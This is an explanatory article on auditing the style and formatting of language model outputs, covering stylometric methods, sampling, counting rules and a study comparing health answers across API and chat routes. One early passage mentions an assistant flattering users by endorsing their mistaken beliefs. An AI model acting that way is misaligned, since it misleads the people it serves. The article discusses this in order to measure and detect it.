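# Auditing the style and structure of language model outputs

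## What it means to check form rather than content

Auditors usually read a language model's responses for content, meaning what a response claims, recommends or does, and whether that is true, safe or useful. They can also check form, which covers length, layout, punctuation, word choice, sentence patterns and the order of the parts. Checking form is mostly counting and comparing, which can be done without understanding the response. Auditors use form checks to find a model's verbal habits, to identify which model wrote a text, to detect that a company has swapped the model behind a service, and to keep attractive formatting from inflating a model's scores.

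Take an invented example. Someone asks how to store leftover rice, and the model answers:

> Great question! Cooked rice keeps well if you chill it quickly.
>
> **Storing cooked rice**
>
> - Cool it within an hour.
> - Seal it in a container.
> - Eat it within four days.
>
> It's not just about taste, it's about safety.

A form check of this response records that it has 37 words, one heading and three list items, that it opens by praising the question, and that its last sentence uses the pattern "not just X, it's Y". A content check assesses whether four days is a safe limit and whether the person wanted to know about freezing, so the checker, whether a person or another model, needs to know something about food. Changing "four" to "nine" would make the advice risky without changing anything in the form record, or even the number of letters in the response.

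Checks of form and content can also give different results for flattery. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* that an assistant can endorse a user's mistaken belief in a single sentence, and can repeat itself while rejecting a false claim. Counting phrases of praise therefore measures only how often the model uses them. To find out whether the model flatters people into error, an auditor has to compare what it endorsed with what the situation warranted.

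### Levels of form

Auditors call a measurable property of a text a feature. Stamatatos (2008), in *A Survey of Modern Authorship Attribution Methods*, sorts features by the software needed to measure them. For the simplest, an auditor treats the text as a string of characters and counts punctuation marks and capitals, or measures how often short runs of characters occur. Measuring these runs requires no knowledge of the language and still works when words are misspelled. The misspelling "contaner" shares four of the seven three-letter runs in "container", whereas a word counter treats the two as different words.

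Word features include the rate of a particular word, the length of sentences and the variety of the vocabulary. The obvious measure of variety divides the number of different words by the total number of words. Because new words appear more and more slowly as a text goes on, a long response scores lower than a short one by the same writer. Stamatatos judges such measures unreliable on their own.

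Word counts also discard word order. An auditor can recover some of it by running a tagger, a program that labels each word with its grammatical class. "Cool it within an hour" and "Seal it in a container" share only the word "it", yet both run verb, pronoun, preposition, article, noun. Form also includes layout, such as headings, lists, bold type, paragraph length, greetings and sign-offs. Stamatatos finds these features especially useful in very short texts, which contain too few words for stable rates. An auditor can also check the order of a response's parts. The rice response goes from praise to a brief answer, a heading, a list and a closing contrast, and a model could use the same sequence to answer a question about mortgages.

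Deeper analysis introduces more error. Counting commas involves no guesswork, but working out the grammatical structure of a sentence involves a lot, and the mistakes add noise to the results. The software has improved a good deal since 2008, but that difference remains.

### One response, many responses, a stream

Some form checks work on a single response. If a customer wants answers under 100 words with no headings, a program can pass or fail each answer separately. Checking for a habit requires many responses, because one "Great question!" doesn't show a habit. Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern only weakly tied to what the occasion calls for. An auditor can identify one only across comparable contexts or over a long conversation. An auditor can also track one service's responses from day to day and look for changes. Most methods in the field are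 for studying many responses together or tracking them over time, and they give poor evidence about any one text.

Even a count taken over many responses needs a baseline, which is a set of texts to compare it with. Suppose 60 of 200 model responses open by praising the question, and 4 of 200 human answers to the same questions do. The rates are 30% and 2%, so the model praises the question 15 times as often. The comparison misleads if the baseline is poorly chosen. Technical writing has to repeat its terms, and a reply to someone in distress may properly offer reassurance, so Wu and colleagues want the baseline texts to have a similar purpose and audience to the responses. They also want lengths reported, because a longer response has more room for any pattern to appear.

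A check that sorts texts into flagged and unflagged has a false-positive rate, the share of cases without the property that it wrongly flags:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{wrongly flagged cases}}{\text{all cases without the property}}$$

A check with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if the property it looks for is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses came from a substitute model, and the check catches 90 of them with a false-positive rate of 2%. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 genuine responses, so 69% of its 288 flags are wrong. The 90% detection rate alone therefore tells an auditor little about how likely a flag is to be correct.

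### Why a model has habits of style

Training normally begins with pre-training. Developers run the model over a vast quantity of text and have it predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. They adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce the average error, or loss. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$ this is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),$$

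where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Nothing in the formula separates facts from style. A model that learns when a writer prefers "upon" to "on" lowers its loss, just as it does by learning a date.

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, showed how much of an author's style a language model absorbs in training. They trained small models from scratch, each on about 643,000 tokens by one of eight novelists, among them Austen, Dickens and Twain, and measured each model's loss on held-back books. In all ten repetitions, the model with the lowest loss on a book was the one trained on that book's author. Commercial models learn from millions of writers at once, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show what blend of styles such a model ends up with.

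After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on a smaller set of example responses, and it learns the style of the examples as well as how to answer. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, each response gets a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from people choosing between two responses, from a second model that predicts such choices, or from an automatic test, such as whether a piece of code runs. The score generally applies to the whole response, so if raters even slightly prefer friendly openings and tidy lists, training reinforces those features along with accuracy, even if no one intended it.

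Researchers have linked stylistic habits to both early and late stages of training. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) found in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* that models learn recurring sequences of grammatical classes, called syntactic templates, early in pre-training, and that later training does not overwrite them. Wu and colleagues report that a 2024 comparison by Juzek and Ward points to preference training, a later stage, as a plausible contributor to the overuse of certain words, though the exact mechanism is unknown.

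A model's habits tend to last, whatever their origin, because the same parameters produce every response until the developer changes them. But they are only tendencies. In a study of 16 models that Wu and colleagues review, the grammatical features of the prose varied with the prompt and the language as well as the model.

### Where the methods come from

Scholars used stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, long before language models existed, mostly to settle who had written a disputed text. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan suggested in a letter of 1851 that counts of vocabulary might help decide the authorship of the Pauline Epistles, according to History of Information's *Augustus De Morgan Proposes Quantitative Study of Vocabulary in Literary Investigation*. In *The Characteristic Curves of Composition*, Mendenhall (1887) improved on De Morgan's related idea of comparing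 average word length by plotting how many words of each length a writer used per thousand. Two consecutive thousand-word stretches of *Vanity Fair* averaged 4.507 and 4.508 letters a word, but their curves plainly differed. Samples of that size were enough to tell Dickens from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, but chance variation still hid much of a writer's personal style, and Mendenhall concluded that a dependable curve would take 100,000 words.

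The field made its reputation with a study of the *Federalist* papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the United States Constitution. Hamilton and Madison were both credited with the same 12. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, could not separate the two by sentence length, since Hamilton averaged 34.55 words and Madison 34.59. They turned to function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, which carry little meaning of their own. As Cook (2025) recounts in *Analyzing the Federalist Papers*, they cut up a printed copy and counted the pieces. The best single word was "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about once in 6,000. A 2,000-word essay would therefore contain an average of 6 uses if Hamilton wrote it and one third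 of a use if Madison did. If uses fall at random at a steady rate, the chance of finding none is $e^{-6}$, or 0.25%, for Hamilton and $e^{-1/3}$, or 72%, for Madison, so the absence of "upon" favours Madison by nearly 290 to 1. Mosteller and Wallace preferred a formula that lets a writer's rate vary from piece to piece, which makes such odds less extreme, and they combined the evidence of 30 words. They attributed all 12 papers to Madison, with the weakest odds, 80 to 1, for No. 55. To their surprise, the most common function words helped more in telling the two writers apart than the rare words they had looked for. Later methods build on this observation, including Burrows's Delta, which measures the distance between texts from the rates of their most frequent words.

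### The appeal of counting, and the trouble with it

Mendenhall valued the method for being "purely mechanical", with results "independent of personal bias", and auditors of language models like it for much the same reasons. Counting the headings in 100,000 responses costs almost nothing, and a second auditor who applies the same rules to the same texts gets the same numbers. People who disagree about whether an answer on tax policy is right can still agree that it contains nine bullet points.

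Simple counts can also match or beat more complex methods. In *From Small to Large Language Models*, Jeong and Rockova (2025) reanalyzed the *Federalist* papers and got better results from a small statistical model of function-word counts than from embeddings, the lists of numbers that modern language models use to represent a text. Their test covered one set of essays with, in effect, two candidate authors. With tens of thousands of candidates, neural representations of style have generally outperformed explicit counts.

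Interpreting the number still requires judgement. "It's not just about taste, it's about safety" might correct a real misunderstanding or might be padding, and the grammar is identical in both cases. The subject of a text also changes its form. A friend of Mendenhall's who counted letters in *A Christmas Carol* noticed a surplus of seven-letter words wherever Scrooge appeared. Mosteller and Wallace rejected "war" as evidence because its rate followed the topic. The word was absent from 23 of 48 Hamilton papers but appeared more than 14 times per thousand words in another. The usual remedy is to count function words, which Stamatatos calls topic-independent. But Mosteller and Wallace found pronouns and auxiliary verbs dangerously sensitive to context and advised testing the other function words, which seems safer.

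Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured how badly topic can mislead. They trained a classifier, a program that assigns texts to categories, to recognise which English translation of the Bible a passage came from, and controlled how many passages the translations shared. Their measure of overlap is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)},$$

where $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about which translation a passage comes from and $I(C;S)$ is the part of it that knowing the passage removes. At $\alpha = 0$ each translation has its own passages, and recognising the passage is enough. At $\alpha = 1$ both have the same ones, and only style can help. With two translations, a classifier that had trained at $\alpha = 0$ scored 94.9% on test material with the same giveaway and 55.3% once the giveaway was gone, barely better than tossing a coin. One that had trained at $\alpha = 1$ scored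 between 85.9% and 88.6% at every level of overlap. Style was there to learn, then, but the first classifier had mostly learned something else, and its own test score gave no hint of that. An auditor who collects recipes from one model and computer code from another can fall into the same trap.

A writer also often has more than one style. In *Consistent yet Contextual*, Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026) modelled 40,000 people's writing from Reddit, books, mailing lists and Wikipedia, and inferred the number of distinct styles for each person from the data. Of the author models, 21% had one style, 61% had two to four, and 18% had five or more. Removing the subject matter doesn't fully isolate style either. When Stropkay and colleagues masked all the function words in novels by eight writers, models could still reliably distinguish the author's work from other people's for six of them. When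 they masked everything except the function words, models could do so for five. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) treats it as an open question whether style and content can be separated at all.

Auditors of language models have one advantage over the historians, who could not ask Hamilton and Madison to write on a set subject. An auditor can put the same questions to every model, in the same words and as often as necessary. The responses will then share topics, but their content can still differ. Two models may choose different things to mention about leftover rice, and some of the difference in their words will come from that choice.

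## Collecting responses and measuring their form

Decisions about how to collect responses limit what an auditor can learn from counting their features. The auditor first has to decide exactly what question to answer. "Does this model overuse lists?" doesn't specify the version of the model, the users, or the basis for comparison. "Does the chat product put more list items in its health answers than the version programmers use?" specifies most of these, and the auditor can use it to choose prompts.

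The prompts should resemble what users send and leave the feature being measured free to vary. A request for "five tips" forces a list. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) used ten wordings of a prompt to ask 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. One wording banned titles and colons, and 99.99% of the resulting ideas contained no colon. The models also converged on the same phrasing, producing over 100 exact duplicates of common ideas. An auditor who adds a format instruction just to make responses easier to process may measure compliance with the instruction instead of the model's habits.

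Models choose their words partly at random, so the auditor sends each prompt several times, each time in a new session. For every response, the auditor records the date, the exact model version and the route of access. The auditor also records the system prompt (instructions a developer places before the user's message), the temperature (a setting that controls how random the word choice is) and any tools, such as web search. These settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) found in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* that GPT-3.5 Turbo with ChatGPT's long system prompt wrote more like newer OpenAI models than like GPT-3.5 Turbo with a short prompt.

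Failed requests belong in the record too. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports collecting 557 of 627 planned outputs. Models that failed on a prompt once were more likely to fail on it again, so the collected outputs slightly overrepresented models that tended to finish.

The auditor also needs a baseline of texts whose purpose and audience match those of the responses. If the baseline is meant to be human, the auditor has to make sure that people wrote it. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) used only texts from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. A baseline provides a normal amount of variation as well as a normal average. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compared simple features of machine-written story continuations, such as comma rate and word length, with those of matched human continuations. After reinforcement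 learning, the variance from story to story was 0.73 of the human level.

### Features and length

Each feature needs a rule precise enough for a program to apply. The auditor should write the rules before looking at the results, try them on some responses, and compare the program's counts with counts made by hand.

Most counts also need an adjustment for length:

$$\text{rate per 100 words} = 100 \times \frac{\text{count}}{\text{words}}$$

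The response about leftover rice had three list items in 37 words, or 8.1 per 100 words. A 400-word response with 12 items has four times as many items but only 3.0 per 100 words. The rate is a better guide than the count to how heavily a model relies on lists.

Dividing a count by length works when the count grows in proportion to the text's length. Opening praise can occur only once per response, so a rate per 100 words would make long responses seem less flattering. The share of responses that open with praise is a better measure. For vocabulary variety, researchers usually compare texts of equal length so that length doesn't distort the results. Nieth and colleagues cut every text at about 400 tokens, the length at which their grammatical features become stable.

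An auditor can also check afterwards whether length explains a result. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports two such checks on a classifier that separated human from machine text. The first removed word and sentence counts from the classifier's features, and the second dropped the longest 10% of texts from each source. Vocabulary variety and entropy, a measure of unpredictability, stayed among the most informative features in both.

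An audit may need to measure sentence length as well as total length. In *Creative Priming* (2026), one set of responses averaged 410 tokens in sentences of about 11 words, and another averaged 141 tokens in sentences of about 21 words. Total length alone would not show that the shorter responses had longer sentences.

### An audit of health answers

Researchers usually test a model through its API, the interface for programs, while most people use it through a chat product. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, checked whether the two give the same answers to health questions. They took 50 patient questions from an online consultation site, leaving out any that addressed a doctor directly. In April 2026, they sent each question to GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, three times through the API and three times through ChatGPT, and collected 600 responses. In August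 they added ChatGPT Health, the health service in ChatGPT, using GPT-5.3. It activated for only 42 of the questions, which added 126 responses. The other eight questions all concerned the health of someone other than the person asking.

They matched the settings as closely as they could, with no chat history or medical records and an empty system prompt in the API. Their counting rules were as follows:

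- Headings included formatted headings, bold lines standing alone, and short labels ending in a colon.
- List items were the lines of numbered and bulleted lists.
- Emphasis meant stretches of bold or italic type within the text. Bold lines that already counted as headings did not count again.
- A response either contained an emoji or didn't, according to the standard character codes.
- A self-limiting statement was a sentence in which the model restricted its own role with the words "I can't" or "I cannot".

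Pu and colleagues counted the layout features first, then stripped out the formatting marks and measured length and reading grade on the remaining prose. The reading grade, called Flesch–Kincaid, estimates the US school year a reader needs:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

A passage of 100 words and 150 syllables has a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 9.9 if it has five sentences and 6.0 if it has ten. The formula doesn't measure whether the words are familiar or the explanation makes sense. The score also depends on how a program finds the ends of sentences, which is difficult in lists whose items have no full stops.

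The averages differed by route, and the pattern changed with the model:

| Feature | GPT-5.3 API | GPT-5.3 ChatGPT | GPT-5.3 Health | GPT-5.4 API | GPT-5.4 ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 268 | 377 | 373 | 425 | 451 |
| Reading grade | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Headings per 100 words | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| List items per 100 words | 4.1 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Emphasis per 100 words | 0.9 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
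| Responses with emoji | 0.7% | 36.7% | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Responses with "I can't" | 10.0% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 42.0% | 24.7% |

With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's responses were longer, easier to read and much more heavily formatted than the API's. With GPT-5.4, the API's responses were easier to read and more heavily formatted than ChatGPT's. An auditor who tested only GPT-5.3 could easily have concluded that ChatGPT generally adds formatting.

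The length result for GPT-5.4 depends on whether the preamble counts as part of the response. ChatGPT displayed a short preamble about how the model would approach the question, and the API did not. ChatGPT's responses were on average 26 words longer than the API's with the preamble included, and 45 words shorter without it. Either rule is defensible, since the first measures everything the user sees and the second measures only the answer.

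The rule for "I can't" is deliberately narrow. It misses "I'm not able to diagnose this" and ordinary advice to see a doctor, so a lower figure could mean either fewer warnings or warnings worded differently.

To compare clinical content, Pu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that each response added to those in the question. They measured how far two responses agreed with the Jaccard overlap:

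$$J(A,B) = \frac{\text{items in both responses}}{\text{items in either response}}$$

If two responses each name six items and share four, they name eight different items in total, so the overlap is four out of eight, or 50%. For GPT-5.3, a ChatGPT response and an API response to the same question overlapped by 61.5% on average, compared with 65.3% for two responses from the same route. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 58.6% and 61.9%. ChatGPT added slightly more clinical items than the API with GPT-5.3 (6.7 compared with 5.9) and slightly fewer with GPT-5.4 (6.7 compared with 7.4). There was no clear difference in overlap for the levels of care that the responses named, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance.

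So the route changed the form of the responses a good deal and their clinical content a little. But the extraction recorded only whether a response mentioned an item, so a response that recommended a scan and one that advised against it would count as agreeing. Pu and colleagues also didn't grade the advice for accuracy. The Health results are less certain still because they date from four months after the others. OpenAI's release notes listed no change to GPT-5.3 Instant in between, but an unannounced change would look just like an effect of the Health service.

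### How many times to ask each question

Responses from ChatGPT and the API overlapped by 61.5%, while two responses from the same route overlapped by 65.3%, so most of the disagreement was ordinary variation from run to run. Cited webpages varied far more. For GPT-5.4, two responses from the same route shared about 17% of their webpages, and responses from different routes shared 11%. An auditor who collected only one response per route would have the 11% figure but no baseline to compare it with.

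Two runs per question are the minimum for measuring this variation at all. Whether more are worthwhile depends on where the variation comes from. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use a standard formula for pass rates that works equally well for counts. With $N$ prompts and $R$ runs of each, the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{R}\right),$$

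where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between prompts and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between runs of the same prompt. More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose that for list items per response the two variances are 9 and 6. Fifty prompts with one run each give a standard error, the typical size of the error in the average, of 0.55. Running each prompt three times brings it down to 0.47. Spending the same 150 responses on 150 different prompts brings it down to 0.32.

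Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, using two prompts and five runs of each. On average, the models passed or failed a given problem on all five runs about 80% of the time, so repeats added little information. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the margin of error by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. They recommend two or three runs per problem to estimate the variance between runs and between problems, and using the remaining runs on new problems.

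The form of open-ended answers can vary much more. Haase and colleagues sampled each of 12 models 100 times with each of ten prompt wordings. For the number of ideas in a response, the model accounted for 51% of the variance, run-to-run variation for 34% and the wording for 4%. The rest came from models responding differently to the wordings. Under the formula above, repetition would narrow one model's margin of error by up to 44% with these shares. However, all ten wordings set the same task, and repetition would probably help less with more varied prompts.

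The purpose of the audit also affects how much repeats help. If an auditor cares only about 50 particular questions, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty, and only run-to-run variation remains. An auditor who sends the same questions to two services removes much of the difference between topics from the comparison. In both cases, repeats help more than the first calculation suggests.

Three runs were therefore reasonable for the health audit's averages over 50 questions, but they give little information about rare features of the responses to any one question. If a model writes "I can't" in 10% of its responses to a question, three runs will miss it 73% of the time. Haase and colleagues advise at least 50 samples to capture the full range of outputs and the chance of an exceptional one. Even 50 would miss a one-in-a-hundred response about 60% of the time. Detecting a change in a service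 over time requires a separate calculation.

The auditor should average the runs within each prompt before comparing prompts, as both Pu and colleagues and *Creative Priming* do. Treating 50 questions with three runs each as 150 independent responses exaggerates the evidence. It would make the margin of error about 1.6 times too narrow at the median correlation between runs that Zhou and colleagues measured.

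### Errors in the counting rules

Collecting more responses doesn't correct errors in the program that measures them. For *Logical AI OS*, Yuan (2026) wrote a rule-based program to check whether answers in Chinese followed explicit instructions, such as a length limit or a number of items. Two AI models then audited a sample of its verdicts. The first auditor judged that, of the 94 violations the program had reported of instructions about structure, only 30 were real, while 49 came from measuring wrongly and 15 from misreading the request. The program failed to recognise some numbered lists as lists and some first lines as titles, and it treated the simplified and traditional forms of a Chinese word as different words.

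Some of the disagreements came from conventions that nobody had settled, such as whether punctuation counts towards length. Yuan settled them and corrected the program. On the 176 items that the auditors could score, the original program was right on 114 (65%) and the corrected version on 173 (98%). On the 77 items about structure, the original was right on 25 and the corrected version on all 77. But Yuan had used those same 176 items to find and fix the faults, and had no separate test set. The repairs worked where the auditors had found problems, but accuracy on new responses could well be lower.

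The auditors also found no measurement errors in a sample of 60 verdicts that an instruction had been followed, so the faulty rules mostly made models look worse than they were. When Yuan rescored the same responses with the corrected program, one model's passes rose from 186 to 209 out of 329. The difference between two ways of repairing bad answers was no longer statistically significant (p rose from 0.035 to 0.078).

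A sensible rule can also be implemented incorrectly. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reports a check for whether repeated measurements had settled near their long-run average. Its description allowed a difference relative to that average, up to about one unit for averages from 5.3 to 18.0, but the program allowed only a fixed difference of 0.05. At the last run, the program also compared the overall average with itself, so it could never report a failure to settle.

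An auditor can find most of these faults with little work by checking a few dozen responses by hand, including some with unusual layouts. The auditor counts the features without seeing the program's results, then investigates every mismatch. For example, a rule that searches for "can't" with a straight apostrophe will miss the same word with a curly one. After correcting the rules, the auditor needs to count a new batch of responses by hand to estimate how often the rules are still wrong.

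### From single counts to profiles

Single counts can be hard to interpret. If a model uses fewer past-tense verbs and fewer third-person pronouns than people do, the two differences may be separate, or both may reflect that it tells fewer stories. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber published multi-dimensional analysis, a method for grouping such features. He wanted to describe registers, the varieties of language that suit particular situations, such as conversation or news reporting.

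The analyst starts by tagging each text for grammar and counting 67 features. As *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) explains, these include verb tenses, pronouns, passives and softening words such as "barely" and "slightly", all as rates per 1,000 tokens. Some features are far more common than others, so the analyst puts them on one scale by subtracting the average rate and dividing by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread:

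$$z = \frac{\text{rate in this text} - \text{average rate}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The next step is factor analysis, which replaces features that rise and fall together across texts with a few dimensions. Each feature gets a loading on each dimension, a number that shows how strongly the feature is associated with it and in which direction. The analyst then names each dimension based on what the features with large loadings have in common. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns load together on a dimension that Biber called narrative versus non-narrative. The names are interpretations, and another linguist might choose different ones.

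Finally, the analyst scores each text on each dimension. A simple version adds the $z$ values of the features with positive loadings and subtracts those of the features with negative loadings. Suppose past-tense verbs average 40 per 1,000 words and third-person pronouns 30, each with a standard deviation of 20. A human story with 60 and 20 scores $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ on these two features. A model's version with 20 and 10 scores $-1 - 1 = -2$, so it is less narrative.

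Milička and colleagues used Biber's six English dimensions to compare 16 models, including GPT-4.5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They gave each model the first 500 words of a human text to continue, and used the rest of the text as the baseline. This matches topic, author and genre very closely. They repeated the study in Czech with a separate set of 137 features and eight dimensions.

People's style also changes partway through a text. The second halves of the English texts were on average 1.5 points more informational than the first. For each dimension, Milička and colleagues therefore calculated

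$$b = \frac{\text{average of (human continuation} - \text{model continuation)}}{\text{standard error of the difference between human halves}}$$

and combined the dimensions into one distance per model.

In English, most models made the texts more informational and more explicit about what they referred to. They imitated the level of narrative quite well. The base version of Llama 3.1, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, came closest to the human continuations. It differed from them about as much as the two halves of a human text differed from each other. In Czech, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, had a distance of nearly 40, which even the worst models in English barely exceeded. Some of that gap may come from scaling distances by the standard error, which shrinks as the number of texts grows, because the two languages had different collections of texts. Temperature had no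 consistent effect, although GPT-3.5 Turbo in text-completion mode did very well at temperature 1 and came second to last at 0. Czech National Corpus' *Interpretable benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* lets readers open any result and see where the individual texts fall.

In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model changes its style between registers as people do. They collected 50 student essays and 50 Wikipedia entries, then had ChatGPT-3.5 write on the same topics from two sets of prompts, for a total of 300 texts. Their multi-dimensional analysis covered the 20 most common grammatical features in 200 of the texts. From these features they derived their own three dimensions, which accounted for about half the variation.

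One dimension separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones in both essays and encyclopedia entries. ChatGPT's texts had more nominalizations (nouns made from other words, such as "development") and more pairs of phrases joined by "and", and fewer adverbs and passives. Another dimension measured how densely the texts packed information. Human essays differed clearly from human Wikipedia entries on this dimension, but ChatGPT's essays were much like its encyclopedia entries. Consistent with this, 18 of ChatGPT's 50 most common words were content words, compared with two of the 50 in the human texts.

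The size of the register effect depended on the prompt. Dentella and colleagues also analysed 27 function words. When they told ChatGPT to pretend to be a student and write 1,000 words, its essays and encyclopedia entries did not differ significantly on the main function-word dimension (p = 0.697). When they asked for a college argumentative essay or a Wikipedia article, the two did differ (p < 0.001), though less than the human texts did. An auditor who used only the first set of prompts would have reported that the model's style did not vary with register.

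Dentella and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT writes this way because it has no communicative needs of its own. Their counts can't test that explanation, and the success of some base models in the English benchmark suggests that later training is at least part of the reason. However, the two studies used different tasks, and continuing 500 words of someone's prose is easier than producing a register from a one-line request.

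Nieth and colleagues tested the harder task more widely, with seven open models and five registers: conversation, academic writing, instructions, stories and news. They gave each model a description of the situation but not the original text, and compared all 67 features at once. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, works much like the comparison of overlaps in the health audit. It adds the average similarity within the human texts to the average similarity within the model's texts, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. The result is close to zero if the groups are alike.

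With 600 texts in each group, every model was further from the human texts than one human sample was from another. Showing the models up to three human examples sometimes reduced this distance, but never to the level between human samples. Qwen models came closest to the human texts in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus 70B came closest in academic writing and instructions, so a single score for how human a model sounds would hide differences between registers. Rewording the prompts changed the distances but not the ranking in conversation, the only register where Nieth and colleagues tested it.

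### Testing many features at once

An auditor who measures many features will find some differences by chance. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, so testing 40 features produces $40 \times 0.05 = 2$ false alarms on average. If the features were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or 87%. But style features are usually related. For example, a model that writes more lists will probably write shorter sentences too. The average is still two, but the false alarms tend to occur together, which can make them look like a consistent pattern.

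The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 40 features, a difference in any one feature needs a p-value below 0.00125 to count as significant. Milička and colleagues corrected their English results for 198 tests this way, which puts the threshold at about 0.00025. The correction protects well against false alarms but misses more real differences.

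The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the features it flags. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the $k$-th with $k \times 0.05/40$, and flags every feature up to the last one whose p-value falls below its threshold. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05, Bonferroni flags one feature and Benjamini–Hochberg flags three.

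How much the number of comparisons matters depends on the results. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) tested 58 features to see whether AI rewriting made personal stories more alike. For Claude Sonnet, 72% of the features showed a significant difference in variance, where chance alone would give about 5%. The overall result holds, though some individual features could still be significant by chance. Pu and colleagues reported more than 50 comparisons without correction. The large differences in formatting are hardly in doubt, but the finding that ChatGPT Health used slightly more headings than ordinary ChatGPT (p = 0.024) could easily be due to chance.

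An auditor can also use the first set of responses only to pick out suspicious features, and then test those features on new responses. Among 40 unchanged features, a first test at the 5% level would flag two on average, and a second test at the same level would flag only 0.1 of those two again.

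## Finding repeated sentence patterns

The profiles and tests described so far count one feature at a time and can miss sentence patterns that readers notice repeating with different words. To find these patterns, Shaib and colleagues searched tagged text for syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech.

### How template detection works

The auditor first runs a tagger over every response. The standard set for English has 36 tags, including DT for words such as "a" and "the", JJ for adjectives, NN for singular nouns and IN for prepositions. One phrase from a film review comes out like this:

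| a | romantic | comedy | about | a | corporate | executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT | JJ | NN | IN | DT | JJ | NN |

The phrase "a humorous insight into the perceived class", from a news summary, also has the part-of-speech pattern DT JJ NN IN DT JJ NN. The two phrases share only the word "a", so a search for repeated wording would not connect them.

Next, the auditor collects every run of four to eight consecutive tags in the responses. A text with $m$ tags contains $m - n + 1$ runs of length $n$, so the seven tags above contain four runs of length four, three of length five, two of length six and one of length seven. The auditor then counts how often each run occurs and keeps the most frequent. Shaib and colleagues kept the top 100, and in their film summaries the rarest of these occurred four times.

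An auditor can list the 100 most common templates in any collection of texts, so finding templates doesn't by itself show that a model is repetitive. The auditor has to compare how often the templates recur, and in how many texts, with a baseline.

The last step is to look up the words that matched each template, because the tags alone don't show whether a pattern is a mannerism or ordinary English. In 500 film summaries by OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, one eight-tag template occurred 56 times. In one summary it matched "The film has also been praised for its", which looks like a mannerism. The template DT JJ NN IN DT JJ NN, by contrast, is hard to avoid in English.

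### Three measures

Shaib and colleagues measure repetition in three ways. The first is the compression ratio. They join all the tags into one long text and compress it with gzip, a common program that saves space by replacing repeated strings with short references to earlier ones:

$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{size of the tag text}}{\text{size after compression}}$$

If 12,000 characters of tags compress to 2,000, the compression ratio is 6. If they compress only to 2,400, the ratio is 5, which means the tags are less repetitive.

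The other two measures use the list of templates:

$$\text{template rate} = \frac{\text{texts with at least one template}}{\text{all texts}}$$

$$\text{templates per token} = \frac{\text{average number of templates per text}}{\text{average number of words per text}}$$

Suppose four summaries have 20, 30, 50 and 100 words, and contain zero, one, two and five templates. Three of the four contain a template, so the template rate is 75%. The average summary has two templates in 50 words, which gives 0.04 templates per token.

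The template rate stops being informative once nearly every text contains a template, because a text with ten templates counts the same as a text with one. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) used the 100 most common six-tag sequences to compare *SimpleStories*, a collection of machine-written stories, with an older collection, *TinyStories*. The template rate was 88.9% for *SimpleStories* and 100% for *TinyStories*. The difference in templates per token was proportionally much larger, with 0.016 for *SimpleStories* and 0.026 for *TinyStories*.

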